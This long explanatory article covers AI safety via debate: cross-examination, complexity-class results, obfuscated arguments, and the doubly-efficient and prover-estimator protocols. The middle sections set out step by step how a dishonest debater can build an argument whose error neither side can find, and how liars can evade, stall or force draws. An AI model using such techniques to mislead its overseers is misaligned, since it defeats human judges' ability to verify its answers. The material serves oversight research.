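A question and its answer may each take up to 200 characters. Bob can ask the same question several times, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to show. This happens outside the main debate, so it takes little of the judge's time. Barnes and colleagues wrote that the rule seemed to help in practice, but they gave no accuracy figures with or without it. They also thought a mix of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it.

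### A proof that nobody writes out

After a practical failure, a conversation with Chelsea Voss inspired the cross-examination rule. The team presented it with a theorem that cross-examination raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, which theorists believe is strictly larger.

For example, Alice claims that a map of 2ⁿ countries can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match. A short program computes which countries share a border.

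1. Bob names two countries.
2. The judge runs the program to confirm that they are neighbours.
3. The judge asks one copy of Alice for the colour of one country, and another copy for the colour of the other. Neither copy sees the other's question.
4. The judge repeats step 3 with new copies, say 40 times. Bob wins if the two colours ever match. Otherwise Alice wins.

If Alice's claim is true, she can choose a correct colouring before the debate, and every copy will answer from it. Neighbours never have the same colour, so she wins whatever Bob does.

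Suppose instead that no correct colouring exists. Each country has a favourite colour, the one that copies of Alice are most likely to give for it. Since there are only three colours, a copy gives the favourite with probability at least 1/3. The favourites together colour the whole map, and since no colouring is correct, some two neighbours must share a favourite. Bob names those two. Each time the judge asks, both copies give the shared favourite with probability at least 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Alice's chance of surviving 40 attempts is therefore at most (8/9)⁴⁰, which is less than 1%.

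The colouring exists only as the answers that Alice's copies would give. The judge hears about only two countries, but Alice has to answer as if the whole colouring already existed, because her copies don't know which two Bob will name. Theorists can translate any problem in NEXP into a colouring problem of this kind, so the method covers the whole class. If the judge questions only Alice's copies, no protocol can go beyond NEXP, because a table of her answers to every possible question is exponentially long and can be checked in exponential time against everything Bob might do.

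Barnes and colleagues explain the idea with a version of the halving game from the 2018 proof. That game can't go beyond PSPACE because Alice's snapshots of the computer's memory have to fit into the debate. If the memory is too large, she can describe the halfway snapshot only vaguely, and exponentially many real snapshots may fit her description. Some of them agree with the first half of the run and others with the second, as with the two meanings of "displacement", so Bob can't tell which half to dispute.

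With cross-examination, Bob can ask copies of Alice from the start of the debate about single bits, such as bit 5,000 of the snapshot at the halfway point. The copies' most likely answers define a full snapshot for every step of the run. Bob plays as if Alice had written out all these snapshots, and narrows the dispute to one false step that involves only a few bits. If Alice gives those same bits, the step breaks the program's rules. If she changes one, Bob asks the copies about it until one contradicts her.

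Barnes and colleagues thus saw the ambiguity in their physics debates as a practical form of the PSPACE limit. The parallel is loose, because the theorem is about descriptions with exponentially many readings. They acknowledge that one question can resolve an ambiguity with only two readings, and the iceberg's displacement is such a case. The debates gave the team a reason to look for the rule, but they are not evidence that physics puzzles need the power of NEXP.

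### Allied provers and opposed debaters

Theorists had reached NEXP by separate questioning long before. Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson introduced multi-prover interactive proofs in 1988. In these proofs, a verifier questions two provers who are on the same side. The provers can agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate during the questioning. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved in 1991 that such proofs can verify every problem in NEXP.

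Babai, Fortnow and Lund's verifier has nobody to point out the one bad border among 2ⁿ, so they used algebra, as Shamir did, and their theorem, like his, fails for some oracles. In cross-examination Bob finds the error, so the argument needs no algebra and still works with an oracle, provided each query is short enough for the judge to read.

| Who answers the judge | How the judge finds an error | Class | Works with any oracle |
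|---|---|---|---|
| One prover | Random checks and algebra | PSPACE | No |
| Two opposed debaters | The opponent points to it | PSPACE | Yes |
| Two allied provers, kept apart | Random checks and algebra | NEXP | No |
| Two opposed debaters with cross-examination | The opponent points to it | NEXP | Yes |

In return, using opposed debaters requires a stronger assumption than a multi-prover proof does. The judge must rely on Bob to play well, whereas a multi-prover verifier doesn't have to trust any of the provers.

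### Copying a person, copying a model

Nobody can copy a person, so the team devised two substitutes. In one, called backtracking, if Alice's answer to a question surprises Bob, they return to the point where she made the original statement, she commits to that answer, and they replay the debate from there. This requires good faith, because a losing debater could backtrack forever.

The other substitute used teams of two. Alice's partner leaves the room before the debate. If Bob thinks that Alice has changed her meaning, her partner reads the debate up to the disputed statement and answers the same question as Alice. Bob's partner then compares the two answers and guesses which came from Alice's partner. If the guess is right, Bob's team wins. The researchers had not tested this version when they published the rules. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano (December 2020), describes a simpler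 version in which the absent partner answers all the questions about the earlier statement. This rewards debaters for leaving clear notes about what they mean.

Copying is easy with a language model, because its only record of the debate is the text in its input. Developers can run the model again on the transcript up to the disputed statement. They can get several independent copies by giving each run only its own question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues formally defined cross-examination in 2023 and built a later protocol on it. They called the definition "quite natural" for language-model debaters. Researchers still use the rule in theoretical work, for example in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026).

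Further human debates in 2020 exposed other loopholes. A liar could make only true claims that together gave a false impression, leaving Bob with no false claim to dispute. Barnes and Christiano therefore let debaters dispute whether the claims in a round really supported the answer. Liars could also stall by raising the same question repeatedly, so debaters had to give up a small part of their score to choose the next topic.

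Scoring debates as wins and losses can reward overconfidence when debaters give probabilities. Suppose the honest debater gives an event a 98% chance and the liar gives it 99.99%. The event happens 98 times in 100, and each time the liar's forecast looks better. Barnes and Christiano replaced wins and losses with a score that penalizes overconfidence so heavily that honest probabilities do best on average.

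### Objections and replies

Several readers of the 2020 write-up found ways to abuse the team version. One pointed out that a blind guess between two answers is right half the time, so any debater with less than an even chance of winning should demand such a guess. Under a proposed alternative, both teammates would answer a yes-or-no question, and the challenger would win if they disagreed. But the challenger could then ask something so obscure that two honest teammates might answer differently. Language models are open to a similar attack because their answers to the same question can vary by chance, and an opponent who can ask ten times will show the judge the most damaging answer.

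Another reader questioned whether Bob can predict what Alice's copies will answer, as the proof requires. Barnes and colleagues had assumed that he can, because both debaters are copies of one model. The reader objected that two copies working on separate puzzles would each know only their own solution. A respondent suggested letting the debaters share their internal computations, in effect consulting one model twice. The respondent conceded that such details were uncertain, but considered this a smaller doubt than whether anything like debate would work at all.

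Barnes and colleagues thought that the game has no equilibrium. A map of four countries that all border one another shows why. With three colours, at least one pair of neighbours must match, and a lying Alice can choose which pair. Bob can name the pair if she always chooses the same one, but she can choose another if he always names the same one. Rock-paper-scissors players avoid this problem by choosing at random. Alice can't, because copies that choose separately will not settle on the same colouring, and Bob knows anything they could have agreed on beforehand. No single Bob beats every lying Alice, so the game offers only a Stackelberg guarantee against false claims, and Barnes and colleagues feared that training might be unstable.

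A more general worry in the comments was that training would produce systems good at convincing people, whether or not the systems are right. One reply treated this as an empirical question about human psychology. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Barnes agreed that this was a real problem but thought many of the failings of human debate were fixable. She argued that people had hardly tried to design debates for truthfulness, and that human debates lack several tools, such as questioning saved copies.

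The NEXP result soon became a benchmark for other proposals. Evan Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) ranked ways of training AI systems by the problems they could solve under optimal play, placing debate at PSPACE and debate with cross-examination at NEXP. Some proposals went beyond NEXP by letting the judge handle pointers to texts of unlimited size. One commenter objected that nobody can build a machine that plays such games optimally, so proofs about optimal play don't show that real systems would be safe. Another replied that it is still useful to know what happens at the optimum, just as engineers have more confidence in a learning algorithm if it provably converges with unlimited resources.

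The objection is especially strong against cross-examination, because Bob has to find one bad border on a map with 2ⁿ countries. When Barnes and colleagues published the rule, they were already studying arguments too large for either debater to check.

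## Arguments with an error nobody can find

By late 2020 the OpenAI team had rules against evasion, ambiguity and stalling, but in December Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater could still often avoid defeat by building an argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. They called this an obfuscated argument and had no fix for it.

Barnes and Christiano drew argument trees, in which each claim rests on subclaims, for false answers to the physics puzzles still used in the debates, including ones about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. In one tree, the false answer "It speeds up" rests on a "yes" to each of two subquestions, and each "yes" is supported in the same way. The honest debater knows the answer is wrong because he has solved the puzzle by another route, but he can't tell which "yes" is the mistake, either at this split or at the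 next. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw without reading every claim in the tree. One reader noticed that in the ball puzzle the honest debater had doubted every part of the liar's case equally, like someone who knew only that the conclusion was false.

### How to hide an error

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for an Alice who must defend an answer that may be false:

1. She picks a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.
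2. She makes sure that it sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that assuming it would really help her case.
3. She argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies her answer.
4. She does the same again for whichever part Bob disputes.

After many repetitions, either the debater is defending something true or she has collected so many false assumptions that a false answer is easy to support.

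In formal logic the trick works exactly. Logicians count "if P, then Q" as false only when P is true and Q is false. To defend a false statement X, Alice picks some statement Y that is as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

- If Y, then X.
- If "if Y, then X" is true, then X.

Together the two claims imply X. Bob knows that X is false, so he knows that exactly one of them is false. It is the first if Y is true and the second if Y is false, so he can't tell which without knowing whether Y is true. Alice can then split the claim he picks in the same way, using a new Y. After 20 splits, the full tree has about a million claims at the bottom, and exactly one is false. Alice has stated only 40 claims, and she doesn't know where the false one is either. If Bob guesses at every split, his chance of reaching it is about one in a million.

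### Numbers too large to factor

In the standard example, Alice claims that an enormous number *N* is prime, when it is the product of two large primes.

Bob can discover that she is wrong without finding a factor. If *N* is an odd prime, dividing 2ᴺ⁻¹ by *N* always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, although the calculation gives no hint that 91 = 7 × 13. The Miller–Rabin test refines this idea and is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in their paper on prover-estimator debate, describe how Alice can still avoid defeat:

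1. Alice divides the numbers between 1 and *N* into several intervals, say ten, and claims that none of them contains a factor of *N*.
2. Bob runs the Miller–Rabin test and learns that *N* has factors, so at least one of her ten claims is false.
3. Bob picks an interval. Alice divides it into ten smaller ones and makes the same claim about each.
4. When only one number is left, the judge checks whether it divides *N*.

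Bob wins only if he ends on one of the two prime factors. If *N* is 91, he can find 7 by trying small numbers. Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit (2,048-bit) number published as a factoring challenge, for which only two of more than 2²⁰⁴⁷ possible endings let him win. If Bob could reliably pick the right interval, he could factor the number, and RSA encryption depends on nobody being able to do that. The largest such number anyone has publicly factored has 896 bits. Weis (2026) found its two factors in September with the AI model Claude and gives them in *RSA-896*. In December 2026, the record-tracking website *Is RSA broken?* estimated that RSA-2048 would be about 35 billion times harder to factor.

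### What the theorems ask of Bob

In the PSPACE proof, Bob wins by picking a false half of Alice's claim each time. An obfuscated argument still has a false half, but he can pick it only if he can recognise it. Similarly, in the NEXP proof he has to find the bad border on the map. Both proofs assume Bob has unlimited computing power, so they leave out how much computation these choices take. In the primality example, Alice computes almost nothing, while Bob would need to do a calculation that nobody has managed.

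Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best play in a debate might be too hard to compute. Barnes and Christiano added that a dishonest debater could often create this situation on purpose, in plain language, and that doing so seemed hard to distinguish from honest play.

They had never expected real debaters to have unlimited computing power. They had hoped that trained models would learn clever ways of representing hard problems, and that a debate would let the models explain only the disputed parts to the judge. They now thought this too optimistic. In their analogy, if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the version of NP in which the checker may use randomness, which is far below NEXP. In the 2018 game, a single statement from Alice is already enough for the judge to settle questions in NP, so under this limit the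 later rounds would hardly enlarge the class of questions the judge can settle.

### Why the judge can't throw such arguments out

If the judge ruled for Bob whenever he said that Alice's argument must contain an error somewhere, a lying Bob could defeat a correct argument. For example, an honest Alice could claim that RSA-2048 is composite and support this with the result of a primality test and a proof that the test is reliable. Bob could reply that her proof contains a mistake he can't find. Calling a draw whenever nobody can find the error would be no better. Buhl and colleagues describe obfuscation as a way for a liar to force a draw, and Barnes told AXRP in 2021 that forced draws worried her as much as a liar winning, because a method that always ends in draws is unusable.

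Spot checks don't help much either, because nearly every step of the dishonest argument is correct. A judge who could check enough steps to find the error wouldn't need a debate, because the debaters could write out their whole proofs and a model trained to imitate a human checker could go through them.

Barnes and Christiano did not think that primality itself would defeat debate. The honest side might convince the judge that a mistake in the proof behind the test would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048, so Bob's failure to find a mistake counts against him. They thought the physics arguments were harder to tell apart. They drew parts of two honest trees for comparison, and each had about 30 claims with less than half of the tree filled in. For the claims at the bottom, the largest difference between the two sides' probabilities was about 100% against 96%. Such differences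 matter in a long argument. If 30 independent steps are each 99% certain, the probability that all of them are correct is 74%, but at 96% each it falls to 29%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

Honest arguments get this long because experts often know things for reasons that a layperson can't follow. A physicist may see the answer at once, using concepts and instincts developed over many problems, but in a debate she has to justify those instincts or do without them. Her argument then no longer matches her thinking, so such a mismatch doesn't show that a debater is lying. A judge could achieve soundness, meaning that liars don't win, by rejecting every long and fragile argument that might be obfuscated, but would also reject many correct answers. For this reason Barnes, commenting in 2025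 on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate*, described obfuscation as a problem of completeness.

### Iterated amplification has the same weakness

In iterated amplification, a related training proposal by Christiano, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into subquestions and passing them to a model. A second model learns to imitate the person and the first model working together. The process then repeats, so each new model approximates a larger tree of questions and answers.

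There is no opponent to fool here, but a split can still include questions that the model doesn't know how to answer. Suppose the system tests whether *N* is prime by asking the model about ten thousand intervals. For each one, the model answers that it almost certainly contains no factor. At least 9,998 of these answers are right, and the person who combines them concludes that *N* is prime. Barnes wrote in reply to a reader that it isn't always possible to tell such a tree from a sound one without unpacking all of it.

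### How common the problem is

The evidence that dishonest debaters can generally produce such arguments is thin. Barnes said in the AXRP interview that the team had not shown it robustly. They had written some of these arguments, looked them over and concluded that someone could get good at making them with practice, but they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. She thought she might sense that something was wrong with an obfuscated argument in mechanics, where an argument about energy is often simpler than one about forces, but in quantum physics she would have no idea. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work and infer that debaters in some settings are likely to drift towards it, though a few hand-built arguments are weak support for that inference.

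By 2025, Barnes had come to think it plausible that her recipe doesn't work for arbitrary claims, and that the honest debaters in her experiments had used poor tactics. They could have relied more on independent lines of evidence, so that no single error would defeat the whole case. But she also thought it easy to find things a model could know without having a compact, robust argument for them, such as how to translate when it has never seen a translation. Irving agreed that the question needed experiments, and said the studies since 2020 had been too underpowered to detect the problem.

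Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes they know the same things, as two copies of one model would. If Alice is a stronger model than Bob, Irving expects her to find arguments that Bob can't answer, and some other safeguard would be needed.

### Repairs that fell short

The team already had a rule that let Bob state how two claims depend on each other. For example, he can give each a 50% chance of being true and add that if the first is true, the second is certainly false. This makes his position consistent, but the debate still ends on a single claim that is almost certainly true.

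One reader proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments at the start, in language the judge can understand, and then quote from each other's text. Barnes replied that this works and is close to how she would run debates in practice. But it is limited to arguments short enough to write down, so the protocol is again limited to MA.

A second suggestion was to hold a debate about whether Alice's argument is obfuscated. Barnes called this the obvious next step, but worried that Bob's only reason for thinking so might be a feeling, after years of physics problems, that her approach makes things messy. Debate is poor at checking this kind of knowledge. A model may trust a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. In theory, the model could state the rule's success rate on each half of the training data and invite the other debater to say which figure is wrong, but neither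 debater will have kept the records needed to tell.

Barnes and Christiano also considered trusting only arguments that are small, or so robust that they could be wrong only if they contained many errors, since random checks can then find a flaw. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified this way. To cover knowledge that step-by-step argument can't establish, they turned to imitative generalisation, a separate proposal for checking what a model has learned from its data.

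In 2024, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposed that Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of question she relies on. In the primality example, he secretly multiplies two primes and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the factors of the product. If the copy claims it has none, he reveals the two primes. This works only if Bob can make up questions whose answers he knows and Alice cannot tell them from the real ones.

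Some questions don't allow this. A cryptographic hash function scrambles any input into an output that nobody can predict without computing it. If the question asks for an input that gives a certain random-looking output, Bob can make up a similar question by choosing an input and computing its output. If the output has to be all zeros, he can't do this, because finding even one suitable input is hard. A reader also pointed out that Alice's copy could answer "I don't know." The reply was that this would count against Alice only if the made-up question were provably about as hard as the real one, and that nobody knew how to state that condition in a useful form.

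Two protocols have formal guarantees against obfuscation. Doubly-efficient debate makes Alice write out her whole argument, and prover-estimator debate lets Bob answer with probabilities instead of pointing to the error.

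## Doubly-efficient debate: honest debaters with limited computing power

An obfuscated argument works because answering it would take the honest debater far more computing power than the liar used to build it. In the 2023 paper that introduced doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues looked for protocols in which the honest debater can win with a modest amount of computation, even against a liar with no computational limit. In the slides for a later talk, they add that human judgement is noisy and expensive. The 2018 model did not account for this noise or give a tight count of how many human judgements a debate needs.

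### The definition

A protocol gives instructions to an honest Alice, an honest Bob and the judge. Three quantities measure its cost:

- the running time of the honest debaters
- the running time of the judge
- the number of questions that the judge puts to people

Completeness and soundness also become probability bounds. An honest Alice defending a correct claim must win with probability at least *c* > 1/2, and a lying Alice may beat an honest Bob with probability at most *s* < 1/2. Both bounds must hold even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. A debate is doubly efficient if the honest debaters need only polynomial time and the judge needs much less, at most linear in the length of the input and of a single question to a person. Ideally, the number of questions to people does not grow with the length of the computation. The name comes from earlier work on delegating a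 computation to a single untrusted prover.

One honest strategy has to work against every opponent, which cross-examination in its NEXP form doesn't guarantee against false claims.

### One bad line in a transcript

For a program that runs for *T* steps and uses *S* bits of memory, the simplest protocol is again the halving game. Alice gives the program's state at each midpoint, and Bob picks the half he disputes.

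Each honest debater needs time of order *T* log *T*. Alice runs the program once to learn all the midpoints, and Bob does about as much work to see which half is false. The factor log *T* comes from tracking the program's position in memory. The judge needs time of order *S* log *T*, because there are about log *T* snapshots of *S* bits each, and asks a person at most one question. For a program with a million steps and 10,000 bits of memory, the judge reads about 20 snapshots, or 200,000 bits.

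In the 2018 work, *T* could be exponentially large, and the honest debaters had to handle that. Here *T* is polynomial, so playing honestly takes little more computation than solving the problem. The rest of the approach is not new, and in the 2024 version of the paper Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their results for consistent judges are close to classical ones.

If the judge doesn't have to read everything, an even simpler protocol works. Alice writes out the whole run of the program, including her predicted answer wherever the program asks for a human opinion. Bob names a step he claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step, asking a person at most one question. The protocol for circuits is similar: Alice writes out the output of every gate, and Bob points to a wrong one.

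Suppose the program counts the clauses of a contract that a lawyer would call unfair, and accepts the contract if there is at most one. Alice falsely claims that it accepts this contract:

| Clause | Alice's prediction of the lawyer's view | Her count of unfair clauses so far | The lawyer's actual view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fair | 0 | Fair |
| 2 | Unfair | 1 | Unfair |
| 3 | Fair | 1 | Fair |
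| 4 | Fair | 1 | Unfair |
| 5 | Fair | 1 | Fair |

Bob names her prediction for clause 4, and the judge shows that clause to the lawyer. If Alice had predicted "unfair" but left the count at 1, Bob would have named the count, and the judge could have corrected the sum without asking anyone. With 5,000 clauses Alice would have to write 10,000 entries, but the lawyer would still read at most one clause.

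The honest debaters again need time of order *T* log *T*. The judge's time falls to order *l* log *T*, where *l* is the length of a question to a person, because a step depends on at most about *l* earlier bits and the judge needs an address of about log *T* bits to find each one. The judge's time no longer depends on the size of the program's memory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as debate with cross-examination. Their definition of cross-examination includes both questioning a copy of Alice and letting the judge read selected parts of the transcript, and this protocol uses only the second.

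Unlimited computing power doesn't help a dishonest debater, because a false result needs at least one false step, and Bob can find it by running the program himself and comparing transcripts line by line. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate assumes two models of equal ability, one of which is truthful. This protocol doesn't require equal ability, because the honest debater only has to be able to run the program. But the judge does depend on Bob being truthful, since nobody else will look for the false step.

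The saving also depends on *l* being small. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* discusses Robert Moses, who never held elected office but drafted New York laws that gave him enormous power through a few key phrases. The legislators who passed the laws did not understand those phrases, and a lawyer shown one of them alone might also have missed its effect. If people can judge a clause only after reading the whole law, *l* is the length of the law and the protocol saves them no reading.

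### When people disagree

In the example so far, the lawyer always gives the same answer to the same question. To allow for disagreement, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat each answer as random, as if the judge asked a person picked at random. Developers who train language models on human ratings often model those ratings similarly.

Randomness was a problem for the 2018 game, where Alice could report 100 heads in 100 coin tosses and Bob couldn't fault any single toss. In the new protocol, both debaters take part in each toss. Alice claims that the program outputs "yes" with probability at least 2/3, and Bob disputes this. They produce the transcript one bit at a time:

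1. Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. Separate copies choose the numbers, so neither side can see the other's number first.
3. They add the two numbers and drop any whole-number part. If the result is at most the probability that Alice stated, the next bit is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
4. Bob either lets the debate continue or stops it.

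If Bob stops the debate over a human opinion, the judge puts that question to many people. Bob wins if the share who say "yes" differs from Alice's stated probability by at least a fixed tolerance, and otherwise Alice wins. If Bob never stops the debate, the last bit is the verdict and the judge doesn't have to consult anyone.

For example, if the two numbers are 0.7 and 0.8, they add up to 1.5, and dropping the 1 leaves 0.5. The result is uniformly random as long as one debater chooses at random, so a dishonest debater can't control it. To get 100 heads, Alice would have to overstate the probability of heads on some of the tosses, and Bob could stop the debate at one of those tosses.

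### Small errors that add up

A judge who relies on samples can easily miss very small lies. Suppose a program asks 1,000 people a yes-or-no question and reports whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. Each person would always give the same answer, but Alice misstates every probability by a tenth of a percentage point. The final result will then be wrong about 43% of the time. Bob can stop the debate at any answer, but the judge would need thousands of samples of that answer to notice the error.

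Other programs are much less sensitive. If the program picks one of the 1,000 people at random and reports that person's answer, the same misstatements change the probability of "yes" by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly contrast the average of many answers with their XOR, which is 1 if the number of "yes" answers is odd and 0 otherwise. They argue that the XOR is hardly worth asking for when the answers are uncertain, because one mistake reverses it.

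The Lipschitz condition measures this sensitivity. Write *M*^𝒪(*x*) for the output of program *M* on input *x* when the oracle 𝒪 supplies the human answers. The program is *K*-Lipschitz at 𝒪 if, for every input *x* and every other oracle 𝒪′,

|P[*M*^𝒪(*x*) = 1] − P[*M*^𝒪′(*x*) = 1]| < *K* × (the largest difference between P[𝒪(*z*) = 1] and P[𝒪′(*z*) = 1] over all questions *z*).

If no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability that the program outputs "yes" changes by less than *K*δ. *K* is about 1 for the program that picks one person and about 1,000 for the one that reports odd or even. For a majority vote among 1,000 people, *K* is a little over 2 if each person would say "yes" with probability 90%, but about 25 if opinion is almost evenly split. *K* is never much larger than the number of steps, *T*.

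The proof sets *d* to 150*K*, rounded up. If an honest Bob lets every step pass, Alice's stated probabilities are almost certainly all within 1/*d* of the truth. The debate has then run the same program with a slightly different oracle, so the condition guarantees that the probability of "yes" has changed by less than *K*/*d*, which is at most 1/150. After a further small allowance for unlucky samples, Brown-Cohen and colleagues get a completeness of 3/5 and a soundness of 2/5. Holding the debate about 100 times and taking the majority verdict would raise the honest side's chance from 60% to about 98%.

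The judge asks people on the order of *K*² questions. The square arises because halving a survey's margin of error takes four times as many answers. The judge's time is of order *K*² + *l* log *T*, and the honest debaters' time is of order *K*²*T* log *T*.

Running the program directly, with people answering all its questions, takes at most *T* answers, so the debate saves human labour only if *K* is well below √*T*. For a program of 10,000 steps, that means well below 100. The program that reports odd or even would need far more answers in a debate than without one. A majority vote on an evenly split question has *K* close to √*T*, so a debate saves no labour there either.

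Brown-Cohen and colleagues emphasise the case where *K* is a constant, so that the amount of human judgement doesn't grow with *T*. But the judge in their protocol draws 192*d*² log 100 samples, which is about 20 million when *K* is 1. The program would have to ask people more than 20 million questions before this version of the debate saved any of their time. A more careful proof could surely reduce this number, since the published one leaves wide margins. As it stands, the theorem describes how the amount of human judgement grows and doesn't show that the amount is small.

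### Caffeine and exam results

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the protocol with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. She gives the model a plan for a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies:

1. Search for studies of caffeine and learning in college students.
2. Leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks.
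3. Carry out the statistical analysis.
4. Measure how and why the results differ between studies.

The plan is the program, and the oracle answers whether a flaw is "clear". Alice carries out the plan and records everything relevant to each step, such as the passages that explain why she kept a study. Suppose she excludes a study and predicts that 75% of raters would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob stops the debate there, the judge sends the question to human raters. Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.

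"Close enough" means within 1/(4*d*). With *K* equal to 1, that is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. Alice would win if 75.1% of the raters saw a flaw, and Bob would win if 74% did. The proof assumes that an honest Alice can usually predict human opinion to within a twelfth of a percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that their model may overestimate what AI systems can do here, and they leave open whether roughly correct predictions would be enough.

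Although most raters object to the study, the protocol uses the shared random number to exclude it only with probability 3/4, so about one debate in four would keep it. The guarantee covers only questions on which the plan gives the same answer in more than two thirds of such runs. If the conclusion about caffeine depends on which of several borderline studies are included, the question may have no correct answer in this model.

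The researcher could also ask the model to write the plan and justify each step. The plan and its justification serve as a witness, the complexity-theory term for a proposed solution that a program can check. The debate runs as before, on a program that checks the justification and then carries out the plan.

Only training needs human raters. Unlike in the 2018 proposal, the models still debate once they are in use, but no person takes part. Users trust Alice's output unless Bob objects.

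### A proof checked by computer

Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, announced a version of the stochastic theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. He called it "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper "just a baby step". According to the paper, the main purpose of the Lean version was to learn Lean 4. The paper also advises readers to trust the constants in the Lean version over its own.

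The two versions differ in other ways. In Lean, an outside source supplies the random numbers, so there is no joint coin-flipping to analyse. The project's description, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, explains that the proof covers correctness and counts only oracle queries as time, leaving out memory. The proof also needs a slightly weaker Lipschitz condition, which has to hold only for the input under debate. The computer check makes a slip in the probability calculations very unlikely, but it does not establish whether real human answers behave like the independent random answers in the model.

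### Mistakes that most people share

Sampling more people can't correct a mistake that most of them share. If nearly all raters overlook a subtle statistical flaw in a study of caffeine, Alice can predict that almost nobody will see one, and Bob loses if he stops the debate there.

In 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute suggested a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. They assume people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Bob may then replace the human answers with his own on any questions he chooses, up to that fraction. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive that many errors.

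ε has to be a fraction of a particular set of questions, which is a problem because people might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could learn to steer towards that 1%. One reader also asked how anyone could measure ε without known correct answers to compare with. A respondent said that more expert time can sometimes supply better answers. Failing that, the respondent suggested, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on its task and then lower it a little, though the respondent admitted that this method "isn't amazing".

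### What Alice must be able to write down

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by requiring debaters to write out every step in a form that a person could check. Suppose Alice falsely claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She can no longer rely on vague claims about intervals. Ruling out factors one at a time would take about 10³⁰⁸ divisions, which is far beyond any polynomial limit. She could instead write out a run of the Miller–Rabin test, which takes a few thousand multiplications. But to get the wrong result she would have to falsify a step, and Bob could find it by repeating the calculation.

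In their later paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues called this requirement "a significant sacrifice". A model that writes a large change to a program would also have to document how and why every piece of the code works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In a recursive debate, it would only have to explain the pieces the reviewer disputed.

Compared with the 2018 game, the largest loss is that doubly-efficient debate covers a narrower range of problems. To count the primes among numbers of up to 300 bits, the halving game needs about 300 rounds, whereas a transcript that tested each number in turn would have about 2³⁰⁰ entries. The protocol handles only problems whose solutions people could check for themselves, given enough patience. Formally, these are the problems in NP relative to the oracle or, when answers are random and *K* is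 small, in MA. Barnes and Christiano had already identified this limit for debaters restricted to polynomial time. Doubly-efficient debate therefore reduces human labour but doesn't extend the range of questions that people could in principle check.

The time limit for honest debaters also doesn't count the time spent finding a solution. If Alice claims that RSA-2048 has a factor below a certain size, she can defend the claim with one division once she knows the factor. The theorem allows her to know the factor from the start, even though finding it may be impossible in practice.

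Even when a checkable argument exists, it may be too long to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a model that has learned efficient shortcuts from its training data. Human judgement and the model's reasoning are both computations, so one can presumably imitate the other with only a polynomial slowdown. But if the slowdown is cubic, an argument that takes the model 1,000 steps becomes a billion steps when Alice writes it for people. She also can't write out the justification for a shortcut if it is as long as the training data.

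Bringing recursion back would shorten the debate, but it can also bring back obfuscated arguments. Suppose Alice's argument uses 1,000 shortcuts, each of which would take 1,000 steps to explain to a person. She could write down the results of the shortcuts, let Bob dispute one, and explain only that one. That would take about 2,000 steps instead of a million. But Bob may not be able to check the results without the full explanation. If Alice reports an answer for each shortcut without knowing whether it is right, both debaters may know that one of the 1,000 answers is wrong without knowing which. Bob would have to work through all million steps to be sure of finding it, so recursion would no longer save any work.

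## Prover-estimator debate and its corrected theorem

Doubly-efficient debate prevents obfuscated arguments by making Alice write down every step. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in June 2025, goes back to recursion, so Alice explains only the parts of her argument that come into dispute. Bob now estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than having to identify the false one, and Alice has to show where his estimates are wrong. If her argument contains an error that neither of them can find, she can't do this, and Bob wins.

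Prover-estimator debate does not cover a wider range of questions than doubly-efficient debate, because the right answer, whether "yes" or "no", must still have an argument that people could check. Its advantage is that the debaters follow one path through the argument instead of writing out all of it. The theorem meant to establish this advantage was wrong, and a corrected one replaced it in July 2026.

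### The rules

Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Alice begins by answering the question, and Bob states a probability that the answer is "yes". Alice receives a small opening reward, on average in proportion to the probability Bob gives to her answer. She also says whether his probability is too high, too low or about right. Each round then has four steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into *q* subclaims. A rule that everyone can inspect says how the verdict on the claim follows from the verdicts on the subclaims. It might require all of them to be true, or most of them.
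2. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. He can also say how the subclaims depend on one another, for example that exactly one of them is false.
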